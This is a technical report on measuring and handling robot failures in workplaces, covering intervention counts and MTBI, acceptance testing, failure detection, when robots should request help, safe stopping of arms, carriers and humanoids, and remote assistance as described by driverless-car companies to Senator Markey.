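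A success rate alone doesn't measure how often a robot needs help. At 60 attempts an hour, a robot with a 96% success rate would fail once every 25 minutes on average. If it could recover from most failures by itself, a person might have little to do, but if it could recover from none, 30 such robots would need help 72 times an hour.

### Long deployments and missing counts

In Figure's trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina, two humanoid robots loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture over 11 months and ran for more than 1,250 hours. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets. The robots had to complete a cycle in 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and finish each shift with no interventions. Figure defined an intervention as a human having to pause or reset the robot.

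These are sensible targets, but Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that Figure did not share how well the robots met them. Even one intervention per ten-hour shift would have been impressive for a humanoid. Driverless-car companies also don't disclose how often their remote staff step in.

The published totals allow a rough check on speed. More than 90,000 parts, loaded three at a time, make about 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that is one cycle every two and a half minutes. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the production line, or they may have been slower than the target. In August 2026 a BMW logistics manager said that Figure's robots, by then doing a different job at the plant, were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*).

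At 24 cycles an hour, the accuracy target allows about two bad loads in a ten-hour shift. If a worker straightened a part without pausing or resetting the robot, the shift could still meet Figure's target of no interventions.

The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT chose a less predictable workplace, a working convenience store in Shanghai. On 2 November 2026 six of its humanoids began a 24-hour shift there, which the company streamed live. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, or about 12 per robot per hour. These included 683 customer greetings, 369 orders fetched, 277 rounds of checking and restocking shelves, 147 coffees and 128 tables cleared. A greeting and a cleared table each count as one task, though clearing a table is far harder for a robot.

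Four of the six robots passed the company's assessment. The shelf robot failed because it could not keep up with the shop. The cleaning robot failed because it left its route and went out of the shop after coming across a full bin during the night, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

An AGIBOT vice president, Ren Guanghui, said the company had tracked human takeovers, recovery times and availability. But TechSpot notes that the report of the trial did not specify whether the robots needed human help, maintenance or breaks for charging. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a Chinese account of the broadcast, lists four pass criteria, none of which covers human help: time on duty, number of services, performance across the four periods of the day, and customer approval. It also describes the night period as one in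 which the robots had to look after the shop without a human manager, so it would be useful to know whether anyone had to retrieve the cleaning robot.

AGIBOT (2026) reports that its robots performed 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours, with a 99.99% success rate, during a six-day broadcast from a tablet factory in Nanchang that ended in June 2026. That rate implies only six or seven failures. In another release on its website, AGIBOT reports a success rate of over 99% in continuous operation, but the figure is over 99.9% in what appears to be the same release on the site of the Australian news agency AAP.

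At the stated maximum of 310 units an hour, a 99% success rate would mean three failures an hour, 99.9% would mean one every three hours, and 99.99% would mean one every 32 hours. Someone would have to stay close to the line all day at 99%, but most shifts would pass without a failure at 99.99%.

Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* reports that engineers fixed about 60 problems between the first installation and the broadcast, including sensor errors that made robots collide and mismatches between systems that caused commands to get lost. The 99.99% therefore describes a line that engineers had already spent months debugging, and a new customer should expect problems of its own.

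The share of distance a robot travels without human help doesn't measure how often it needs help. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, describes a fleet of more than 20 robots that carries orders through the streets of Seoul for the food delivery platform Baemin. The 99.2% is a share of the distance travelled, not of journeys as the title says. On a two-kilometre trip the remaining 0.8% is 16 metres, so a person could help on every trip and the figure would still be 99.2%. The fleet covers more than 7,000 kilometres a month, about 56 of them with human help, which could mean 560 interventions of 100 metres each or 5,600 of ten metres.

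The company also reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, and that one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. It did not give the initial intervention rate, so the current rate is unknown. For indoor delivery robots, too, interventions per trip and per hour are more useful measures than a share of distance.

### One shift counted four ways

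Suppose people step in 12 times during a robot's eight-hour (480-minute) shift. A robot wrangler frees it three times, and a remote supervisor answers five requests. A passing worker twice moves a pallet that would have trapped it, and a packer twice notices that it is carrying the wrong item and sends it back. The mean time between interventions (MTBI) depends on which of these the site counts. For simplicity, this example ignores the time the robot stood still.

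| What counts as an intervention | Number | MTBI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by the wrangler | 3 | 160 minutes |
| Also answers from the remote supervisor | 8 | 60 minutes |
| Also pallets moved in advance | 10 | 48 minutes |
| Also wrong items that the packer caught | 12 | 40 minutes |

All four figures are arithmetically correct. A supplier that quotes 160 minutes may be honest, since visits by a wrangler usually take the most time. The buyer still needs the last row, because if any one of those 12 actions had been missed, the robot would have got stuck or gone on with the wrong item.

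Running time also needs a definition. *Habilis-β* divides the whole hour by the number of interventions, including any time people spent resetting the robot. If each reset took 20 seconds, the robot ran for about 51 minutes, and its MTBI was 118 seconds instead of 137. Idle time can make a much larger difference. If a carrier has no orders for half the shift, counting that time doubles its MTBI.

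The intervention count may leave out some human work. In the *Habilis-β* test, staff stirred the objects in the bins by hand after five consecutive interventions, and refilled the bins when they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. Tommoro Robotics disclosed these rules, which make sense in an experiment that compares several models, but in a warehouse the stirring and refilling would be part of somebody's job.

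### Running an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a trial the robot must pass before the buyer makes the final payment or orders more robots. Before agreeing to one, the buyer can ask for records from the supplier's other sites. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, advises companies to request the log of exceptions instead of the highlights, to see how often the robot stops, what it does next and who notices. If a supplier cannot produce such a log, it may not have kept one.

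The buyer and the supplier should write down what counts as an intervention before the test starts, because once they have seen the results they will have an interest in which definition is used. The safest definition is the broad one in the last row of the table above. It should include help from the supplier's engineers, who often stay close to a new installation. For each intervention, someone should record the time, the cause, how long the robot stood still and how long the person spent helping it. The buyer can work out any narrower figure later.

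There should also be a rule for when people may step in, since Jiang and colleagues found that novices tend to do so early. For example, staff could wait until the robot asks for help or has stood still for 30 seconds, unless people or goods are in danger.

The test should cover whole shifts, including the site's busiest and quietest hours, and use its ordinary goods. AGIBOT's shop trial was well designed. It ran through three rush periods and a night, and people deliberately put obstacles in the robots' way and shook a container while a robot was trying to pick up food. A warehouse could do the same with torn boxes and blocked aisles. If the supplier changes the software during the test, the count should start again.

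Someone also has to check a sample of the finished work, because a robot that doesn't notice its mistakes can have a high MTBI even if it makes many of them. Aitu, a Chinese company that makes robots for clothing factories, publishes figures for both success and quality. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard. About 95% of attempts therefore end in an acceptable product, but the figures cover only one type of product and fabric.

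The longer a robot runs without an intervention, the lower the intervention rates that the test can rule out. If interventions occur independently at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours with no interventions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n per hour, a result known as the rule of three.

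Xinhua reports that a robot at a Chinese electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to the robot's maker. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/8, or 0.375 errors an hour, about one every two hours and forty minutes. At that rate, thirty such robots could make about 11 errors an hour. The result is good, but eight hours is too short to show that the robot can work unattended.

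A test with a few interventions can still give a useful upper bound on the intervention rate. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one intervention, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The supermarket robot needed one intervention in about 14 hours, so the upper bound is 0.34 interventions an hour, and its true MTBI could be as short as three hours.

Short tests of a few robots give very imprecise results. In the imagined warehouse, a trial of two robots over one eight-hour shift would average about ten interventions but might well have as few as four or as many as 16. The measured MTBI could therefore be as long as four hours or as short as one.

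Suppose the warehouse wants to be 95% confident that the robots need help no more than 0.06 times an hour, which corresponds to 99.9% of attempts needing no help. Fifty robot-hours without an intervention would be enough, but a robot that needs help half as often as the limit allows would pass this test only 22% of the time. A test that runs for 283 robot-hours and allows up to ten interventions would be fairer to the supplier. It gives the buyer the same protection, and the better robot would pass about three times in four. Two robots on eight-hour shifts would complete it in 18 working days.

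More robots would shorten the test, but ten robots on one day are weaker evidence than one robot on ten days. Robots in the same building face the same broken door or new type of packaging, so interventions tend to cluster, which the formulas don't account for. A test spread over several weeks is more likely to include a day when such a problem occurs.

The site should keep the same log, with the same definitions, after the robots have passed. If the MTBI falls from 100 minutes to 60 in the week after a change of packaging, the new packaging is a likely cause, provided that nobody also changed the counting method.

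## Making the robot notice trouble, stop safely and ask for help

If a robot doesn't detect a mistake, it keeps working, and the mistake turns up later at a packing bench or a customer's door. When it does detect a problem, its software has to decide whether the problem justifies interrupting someone, and the robot may have to wait for an answer without obstructing or hurting anyone.

### Causes of failure, and whether the robot notices

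Engineers usually sort failures by cause. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of failures in robots that work with people, reviews several such schemes, which separate technical failures, such as an overheated motor or a slipping grip, from those caused by people's mistakes and misunderstandings. A failure's cause determines who should fix it, but not whether the robot notices it.

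| Cause | A failure the robot usually notices | A failure it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A motor overheats and shuts down | A worn suction cup leaks slightly |
| Software | A program crashes | The database lists a tote in the wrong place |
| Perception | The camera finds nothing to grip | The software takes two touching boxes for one |
| Planning | No route to the bench is free | The robot skips a step |
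| Physical contact | The suction fails and the box stays put | A part stops just short of its slot |
| People | Someone presses the stop button | Someone loads the wrong item |

The failures in the right-hand column matter most, because nobody receives a request for help. *Stow* (2025) reports on 100,000 attempts by a warehouse robot that packs items into fabric shelves. Its tracking system recorded when an item failed to go in or fell on the floor. People also reviewed every attempt and recorded damage in 244. At that rate, the imagined warehouse with 1,800 attempts an hour would damage goods about 35 times in an eight-hour shift, and would need some other way to detect the damage.

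The shelf-stocking robot in the mock supermarket, which carried on after most of its failures, had a similar weakness. Peron and colleagues traced all its picking failures to misidentified products, none of which had its own recognition model.

Robots cannot detect some failures themselves. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of failures by a medical robot, distinguishes errors that originate in the robot from those that only the user experiences, which may occur even when the robot is technically working. For example, a delivery robot may bring the right supplies to the right ward after the nurse who needed them has left. Only the staff can report that failure, so they need an easy way to do it.

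Several things may go wrong before a task fails, so a site needs a rule for which one to record. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the earliest error that the robot never corrected. Their simulated mobile manipulator succeeded at 80% of single skills but completed only 19 of 100 household tasks that combined several. If failures at each step had been independent, about 41% of the tasks would have succeeded, so the transitions between steps probably caused some of the failures.

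Of the 81 failed tasks, 17 failed because of planning and 43 because of handling. In the other 21, the robot had trouble driving or stopped where its arm couldn't do the job. A robot parked too far from a counter may miss three grips in a row, and an engineer whose log records only the last event would inspect the gripper rather than the parking position. Wang and colleagues diagnosed the failures afterwards, using video and the simulator's exact record of every object, but a working robot has to rely on its own sensors.

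### How a robot detects failure

The simplest detector is a timeout, which declares a failure if a step hasn't finished within a set time. It catches anything that halts progress, but the robot wastes time until the limit is reached. A progress check is faster. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests one monitor that tracks how long it has been since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre. Neither method catches a robot that keeps moving and finishes on time but packs the wrong item.

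The software can catch that by comparing a sensor reading after each step with the reading expected if the step succeeded. The packing robot in *OPA-Pack* (2025) monitors the air pressure in its suction cup to detect a failed grip. Erik Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that Plus One's system has a second camera above the place where the arm puts parcels down. The system uses it to check each parcel's position and detect a second parcel picked up by accident.

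Checking before a step also helps. Wang and colleagues' improved robot measured whether an object was within reach before trying to handle it, and drove closer if it wasn't. It completed 47% of the tasks with this check and 36% without it.

The check has to measure whether the task succeeded. Wang and colleagues warn in their instructions to the robot's planning software that a closed gripper may be holding nothing. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) lists a wrong final check among its robots' typical perception errors, and notes that a program's log records what the program measured, which may differ from what happened. A scale under the tote would provide a second check that doesn't depend on the camera.

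With a confidence threshold, the software scores each choice before the robot acts and asks for help if the score is too low. Plus One's robot arms call a crew chief this way. The method can prevent errors, provided the scores are reliable.

An anomaly detector measures how much a run differs from normal ones. Engineers record successful runs, use the detector to score how unusual each moment is, and set the alarm threshold just above the scores that normal work produces. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If a twentieth successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm in the new run is one in 20, or 5%. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold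 that changes during the run, because normal scores rise and fall as the task proceeds.

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states. New packaging or lighting breaks that assumption. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, a detector set for 5% false alarms raised them in 26.5% of successful runs held back for testing. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training detectors on deliberately altered scenes makes them more robust. A site can also reset the threshold after each change, using runs that a person has confirmed were successful.

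### Asking a model to look at the pictures

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, so engineers can use it to check whether a robot has done its job. Salvi and Hu (2026), in *Fail-RAG*, built such a system at Hitachi America for warehouse work. It combines several video frames into one image, converts that image into a list of 512 numbers, and uses the numbers to find the most similar cases in a library of labelled examples. The model receives these cases along with the new image, then labels each part of the operation, such as the arm or the pallet, as normal, anomalous or unknown, and gives a reason.

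The examples raised the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average across five operations, including unloading pallets and assembling parts. Covering a new kind of failure requires only new examples, not retraining, which suits a site whose goods keep changing. However, the test was small, with three new images for each combination of scenario and frame rate. Collecting several frames also delays the alarm, and for loading pallets the frames were 4 to 20 seconds apart.

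Accuracy also combines missed failures and false alarms, which have very different consequences for a site. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) show how misleading it can be. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to spot failures, had scored about 81% on its developers' own test. But 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On a balanced set, RoboFAC-7B wrongly flagged 28 of 30 successful attempts.

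Navasardyan and colleagues tested how well 13 models could tell success from failure in 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 collections. They scored each model by averaging the share of successes and the share of failures it judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.77. The models did well when an object had visibly gone to the wrong place, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. In the mistakes the researchers inspected, the models tended to judge failures as successes. For example, one model reported that an apple was in a bowl when the robot had dropped it on the way there.

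In the imagined warehouse, 18 of the 1,800 attempts an hour go wrong. A judge that was right about 77% of failures and 77% of successes would catch 14 of the 18 and raise about 410 false alarms. Even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 36 false alarms an hour, two for every real failure. As robots fail less often, a detector needs a lower false-alarm rate to be useful.

Newer models may well do better, and touch or force sensors could settle many cases that pictures can't. Cost is a small obstacle. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) puts the computing cost of a judge that estimates the probability of success at about 19 cents per 1,000 attempts, excluding preparing the images and running the service. At that rate, judging every attempt in the imagined warehouse would cost about 34 cents an hour.

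### When to ask

Asking costs something every time, while staying silent costs something only if the robot turns out to be wrong. The robot should ask when

p × C > c

where p is the probability of an error, C is the cost of that error and c is the cost of an interruption. Equivalently, it should ask when p is greater than c/C.

For example, suppose that lifting two parcels instead of one costs $5 to sort out later, and that a question costs 20 cents in the crew chief's time and the arm's. The arm should ask whenever the chance that it is about to lift two is above 0.20 ÷ 5, or 4%, which means whenever its confidence that it has only one is below 96%.

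The threshold for asking for help should depend on how much the error would cost. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) points out that a failed pick matters little if the item stays undamaged in its tote, because the robot can try again. A dropped item may need a person to fetch it, and a damaged one needs replacing. If a missed grip wastes five cents' worth of time and asking for help costs 20 cents, asking isn't worthwhile even when the arm is certain to miss.

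The rule also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the crew chief gets 3% of these cases wrong, asking removes only part of the risk, and the threshold rises from 4% to 7%.

Above all, the rule needs calibrated confidence, meaning that about 96% of the picks to which the software assigns 96% confidence should succeed. If a new glossy wrapper arrives and the software reports 98% confidence on 1,000 parcels but is right about only 85% of them, it asks about none, and the 150 errors cost $750. Asking about every parcel would cost $200, if the crew chief made no mistakes. Too little confidence also wastes money. If the software reports 90% confidence but is right 99% of the time, asking about 1,000 parcels costs $200 and prevents $50 worth of errors.

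A site can check calibration by grouping logged picks by reported confidence, then comparing each group's confidence with the share of its picks that a person found to be correct. The robot's own record of success can't replace the person's judgment, because it leaves out errors that the robot missed. The check is worth doing on site even if the supplier has already done it. At Suay and colleagues' shipping site, the software found objects far less accurately than it had on the original test images, and calibration may worsen in the same way.

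The time needed to respond to an alarm also limits how many false alarms a site can tolerate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this limit for simulated robot arms that responded to each alarm by abandoning the attempt and starting again. They counted each reset as ten times the running time of a typical successful attempt. In one of their main tests, about 14% of attempts failed. A detector that stopped every failing attempt immediately would save the equivalent of about three resets per 100 attempts. Each false alarm would waste the equivalent of about one and a quarter resets, so the savings would disappear once the detector also interrupted roughly 3% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

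The progress monitor did much worse. It caught 88% of the failures, but by then an average of 60% of the allotted time had passed, so the monitor would have helped only if it raised false alarms in no more than 1% of good attempts. It raised them in 7%, so the robot would have done better without it.

These results come from a simulation in which every failure was a timeout and nothing broke. An alarm that prevents a robot from breaking a crate of glass is worth far more than one that prevents a timeout. Responding to alarms with a short recovery movement instead of a reset also helped, reducing the overhead of having a monitor by a factor of between 3 and 13, though the monitors' benefits still didn't clearly outweigh their overhead in the main tests.

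### Retry, try another way, stop and ask

The robot should begin with the quickest and easiest response that might work. Usually, it retries, then tries another method, then stops safely and asks for help. At any sign of danger, such as unexpected contact with a person, it should stop safely right away.

A robot should look again before it retries, because the first attempt may have moved the object. The robot in *OPA-Pack* rescans the scene after losing suction. Plus One's arms make at least 25 picks a minute, or one every 2.4 seconds, and a crew chief's intervention usually takes about six seconds. A successful retry saves those six seconds, so a 2.4-second retry is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. If second attempts in the log succeed 60% of the time and third attempts 15%, the limit should be two attempts. Fragile goods may justify a limit of one.

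Another method should change whatever might have caused the failure. An arm can grip a different spot or take a different parcel first, and a carrier can choose another aisle. Even a crude change can help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 66 failed runs from many intermediate points. When the robot just continued, 14 of the runs contained a point from which it had at least an even chance of success. That rose to 34 when it could also pause, release what it was holding, back away and start again. The same manoeuvre made results worse when the robot ran deliberately weakened software, so a site should test any recovery routine on its own failures.

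A robot can sometimes set a problem aside and keep working. If an arm at a parcel carrier such as DHL puts down two parcels together, Plus One's system can run the conveyor backwards and drop them into a reject bin for an employee to sort out later.

Robots should leave some problems alone. Nieves gives the example of an arm that puts the contents of a burst box on the conveyor one by one, although the sorting machine downstream can handle only parcels. Plus One keeps such cases out of its training data so that its software doesn't learn to attempt them.

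The site also needs a limit on retries per hour, and exceeding it should trigger a maintenance call. Otherwise, a worn suction cup may cause every box to need a second attempt without any box exceeding its own limit, so the robot never requests help. The retry count for each object should also continue after someone answers a request remotely, so that the robot doesn't keep requesting help with a parcel it can't handle.

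### A safe stop depends on the machine and the place

Engineers can stop most machinery safely by cutting the power. The machinery standard EN 60204-1 calls an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine makes a controlled stop before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, it also makes a controlled stop, but the power stays on.

An industrial arm normally has brakes that hold its joints without power, but it can still drop its load, because suction cups let go when the vacuum fails. A reserve of vacuum, or a gripper that springs hold closed, gives some protection against this. If there is time, the arm should put the load down before it stops. In an emergency there may not be time, so the site should keep people out from under the load.

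A carrier on level ground can stand still indefinitely, but it may block a fire exit or keep lift doors from closing. It has to stop at once if someone steps in front of it. Most other problems, such as a low battery or a blocked route, leave time to drive a few metres to a better place. The site can mark no-waiting zones on the carrier's map and let it enter one only when there is room for it on the far side.

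A carrier that has lost its position can't determine whether it is in such a zone, so the fleet software should use the carrier's last known position and treat the case as urgent. Staff also need a way to release the brakes and push the carrier aside.

Walking humanoids are the hardest robots to stop safely, because they fall when their power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, Siemens, 2026) describes a test with a Unitree humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain, a set of beams across the cell's open side, detected anyone who entered. A safety controller then signalled the robot by radio to stop and stay standing.

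The whole sequence could take about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's stopping time. The relevant safety standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, so a person could get almost 1.8 metres past the curtain before the robot stopped, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side.

Stopping time also depends on where the robot is in its stride. It can brake quickly with both feet down, but if one foot is in the air it has to complete the step first, and stopping too abruptly can topple it. Ding and colleagues interrupted the robot's communications 12 times, and each time it reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a fall can't rule out a fall rate as high as 22%.

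After the halt, the humanoid stays upright only as long as its balancing software, motors and battery keep working. Engineers have established methods for certifying the light curtain and the controller but not the balancing software, so Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system meets the standards that an ordinary robot cell can.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a neural network that predicts whether the robot could make an emergency stop from its current state without falling, so that it can avoid unsafe states. This should reduce falls, but the predictions can be wrong. For now, a site should keep people out of reach of a falling robot, or choose a humanoid on a stable wheeled base where the floors allow it.

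### What to put in a request

A person who receives the message "Robot 7: error" has to investigate. The kitchen staff in the Danish hospital had this problem because their tablet showed only the robots' positions. A useful request might read: "Arm 7, bay 12. Stopped, holding nothing. Lost suction twice on the top parcel. Mark another spot, choose another parcel, or send someone." It includes the machine and its state, the task, what the robot has already tried, and the decision the person has to make.

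A request for help should include pictures. The robot's camera image is often enough for choosing a parcel. A wider view helps when the problem is outside that image, and a few seconds of video from before the stop can show how the problem arose. The request should present the software's diagnosis as a guess, with a confidence level, because the same faulty perception that caused the failure may also have produced the diagnosis.

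The request also needs a priority based on what the robot is blocking and whether it can safely stay there. A carrier stopped outside a fire exit should get help before ten arms with awkward parcels. The request should indicate whether a distant person can probably solve the problem or someone has to enter the robot's area, which requires its own precautions. If nobody answers within a set time, the fleet software should pass the request to a second, named person so that the robot isn't left in a corridor all night.

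## Helping the robot from a distance

A request for help may require a remote supervisor to steer the robot or just to answer yes or no. The more directly a person controls a robot, the more harm a slow connection or a mistake can do.

Some of the fullest public descriptions of remote help come from companies that develop driverless vehicles. In February and March 2026, seven of them described their methods in letters to US senator Edward Markey. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a truck developer, is the first letter in the published collection. Road vehicles are heavier and faster than warehouse carriers, so their crashes are worse, but much of what the companies have learned about questions, delays and connections also applies indoors.

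### Four levels of help

Road-vehicle engineers usually distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, their term for teleoperation. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on how the vehicle's software processes the person's input. It also describes a group of commands, such as releasing a stopped vehicle or ordering a safe stop, that some researchers treat as a separate category. For a workplace, it helps to divide remote assistance further into answers and plans, which gives four levels. The delays in the table are rough guides.

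| Level | What the person sees | What the robot can refuse | Delay it tolerates | Harm a wrong input can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | A picture or live cameras | An answer that its own sensors contradict | Several seconds, or longer if nothing is moving | The robot acts on a false belief |
| Approving or suggesting a plan | The scene, with possible routes | A route with an obstacle in it | Several seconds | The robot goes somewhere it shouldn't |
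| Issuing a discrete command | Cameras and the robot's status | A command outside preset limits | About a second for a short, slow movement | A short wrong movement, or a restart at a bad moment |
| Teleoperation | Continuous live video | Excessive speed and, on some robots, a collision course | About 0.2 seconds in total | A collision at any speed the robot allows |

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a driverless taxi that comes across an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and sends a remote agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The 3D picture can reveal the software's mistake. In a parcel centre, a similar display could show that the software had outlined two touching boxes as one.

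When a robot needs help with a plan, it often proposes one first. Motional's letter describes a car that stops at a pick-up point with unfamiliar traffic controls and sends its proposed plan to an agent, who approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares three ways for a person to specify a path: dragging a mouse along it, placing points for the software to join, and choosing from paths the software offers. Choosing is probably quickest, but it doesn't help if the software has missed the only good path.

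Motional's software won't carry out a plan if it detects an object in the way. That check covers collisions, but a robot often needs a person's approval because its plan would break one of its usual rules. For example, Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, but an agent guided one to do so to let a truck pass on a blocked street. A warehouse carrier might need permission to enter a pedestrian lane. Once a person has approved breaking the rule, the robot may have no other reason to refuse, even if the approval was a mistake.

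A discrete command makes the robot do one limited thing. Tesla's letter lists a short nudge forwards or backwards, locking or unlocking the doors, restarting the systems and changing the destination. A nudge is fairly safe because it ends by itself. At 2 mph, a vehicle travels only about 22 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so an ordinary network delay makes little difference. The safety of other commands depends heavily on the machine. Restarting a parked carrier is harmless, but a walking humanoid could fall over if it is restarted.

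In teleoperation, the operator has to watch and react continuously. *Guiding, not Driving (2025)* presents a touch-screen system that lets a remote operator give a car high-level instructions instead of steering it. It argues that this makes sessions shorter and less tiring, and that delays matter less. The same reasoning applies to a robot arm that a crew chief directs with a click.

### Clicking on a parcel

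At the shipping site that Suay and colleagues studied, Plus One's system put each failed pick in a queue that several crew chiefs could share. If a crew chief couldn't solve the problem by clicking on the robot's image, they could report this from a menu.

At five or six seconds each, the site's roughly 23,000 requests would have taken 32 to 38 hours in total over the 15 weeks. If someone had walked to the robot each time and spent five minutes there, the visits would have taken more than 1,900 hours, about three quarters of all the hours in that period. Remote help made it practical to use the robot while its software was still poor.

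But an arm working at 25 picks a minute would complete the site's 36,000 pick cycles in 24 hours, so at that rate it would have spent more time waiting for answers than picking. The system would become much more useful as the number of requests fell. Suay and colleagues did not report how many requests remained after they retrained the software, so a buyer should ask for that figure.

### Steering through a delay

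A person steering a robot remotely sees where it was a moment ago, and the robot receives each command a moment late. A buyer needs to know the total delay, which includes the time the video takes to reach the operator and the time the command takes to reach the robot. Cameras, signal filtering and the robot's mechanics also contribute.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people used a joystick to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route, with their commands delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

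Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that people were already working harder to keep up. Chen and colleagues propose a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds because their measures levelled off at about that point. This seems too high, since performance had already dropped by then. A limit of about 200 milliseconds would be more cautious, though with only ten participants the experiment could have missed smaller effects at even shorter delays.

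Precise work needs a faster connection. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) tested operators moving a simulated robot hand to targets of 2, 4 and 8 centimetres. Delay was especially harmful in fine tasks because people overshot the target, waited to see the result and then corrected. Once the total delay fell below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further helped less and less. A site that wants someone to guide a gripper into a narrow tote should therefore aim for a delay of about 100 milliseconds, measured from the operator's hand movement to the picture of the robot moving.

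In simulated trials of a remotely controlled arm, *TEAR* (2026) found that a longer delay mainly made successful tasks slower, whereas severe data loss also made more tasks fail. When new commands don't arrive, the arm can keep acting on old ones. Buyers therefore need to know not only a connection's average delay but also how much data it loses and how poorly it performs at its worst.

A slow robot is easier to steer remotely when there is a delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres before the driver's reaction takes effect, while a carrier moving at one metre a second travels 30 centimetres. Even that may be more than the space between the carrier and a rack, so the operator should drive much more slowly in a narrow aisle.

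Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three low-speed crashes under remote control, drawn from Tesla's crash reports. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that wouldn't move forward and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026 a third was driving a car out of a dead-end road at 2 mph when it hit a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope.

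According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the fence and barricade crashes both happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers on board. A person on site may therefore fail to stop a remote operator's mistake in time.

Crash reports leave out trips that went well, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision is true by definition. Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The reports do show that a speed limit reduces the damage from a mistake without preventing the mistake. At 2 mph, a car has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 8 mph. Workplaces can likewise have the robot itself enforce a very low speed limit during teleoperation.

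### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026. He asked how often their remote staff gave help, what the staff could do, how long the signals took and how the companies protected the connection. The table combines the companies' letters with the one-way signal delays in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
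|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths; direct the vehicle to move or stop | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
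| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | 333 at worst |

Waymo and Tesla have made different choices about control. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents respond to requests from the cars, which can use or reject the advice. Waymo has also built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but the company told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

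Tesla's operators can take direct control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access. The company argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo told Markey that it avoids remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay. That fits Chen and colleagues' results, since Waymo's median delays add up to roughly 300 milliseconds for a round trip from its US centres and 500 from those abroad.

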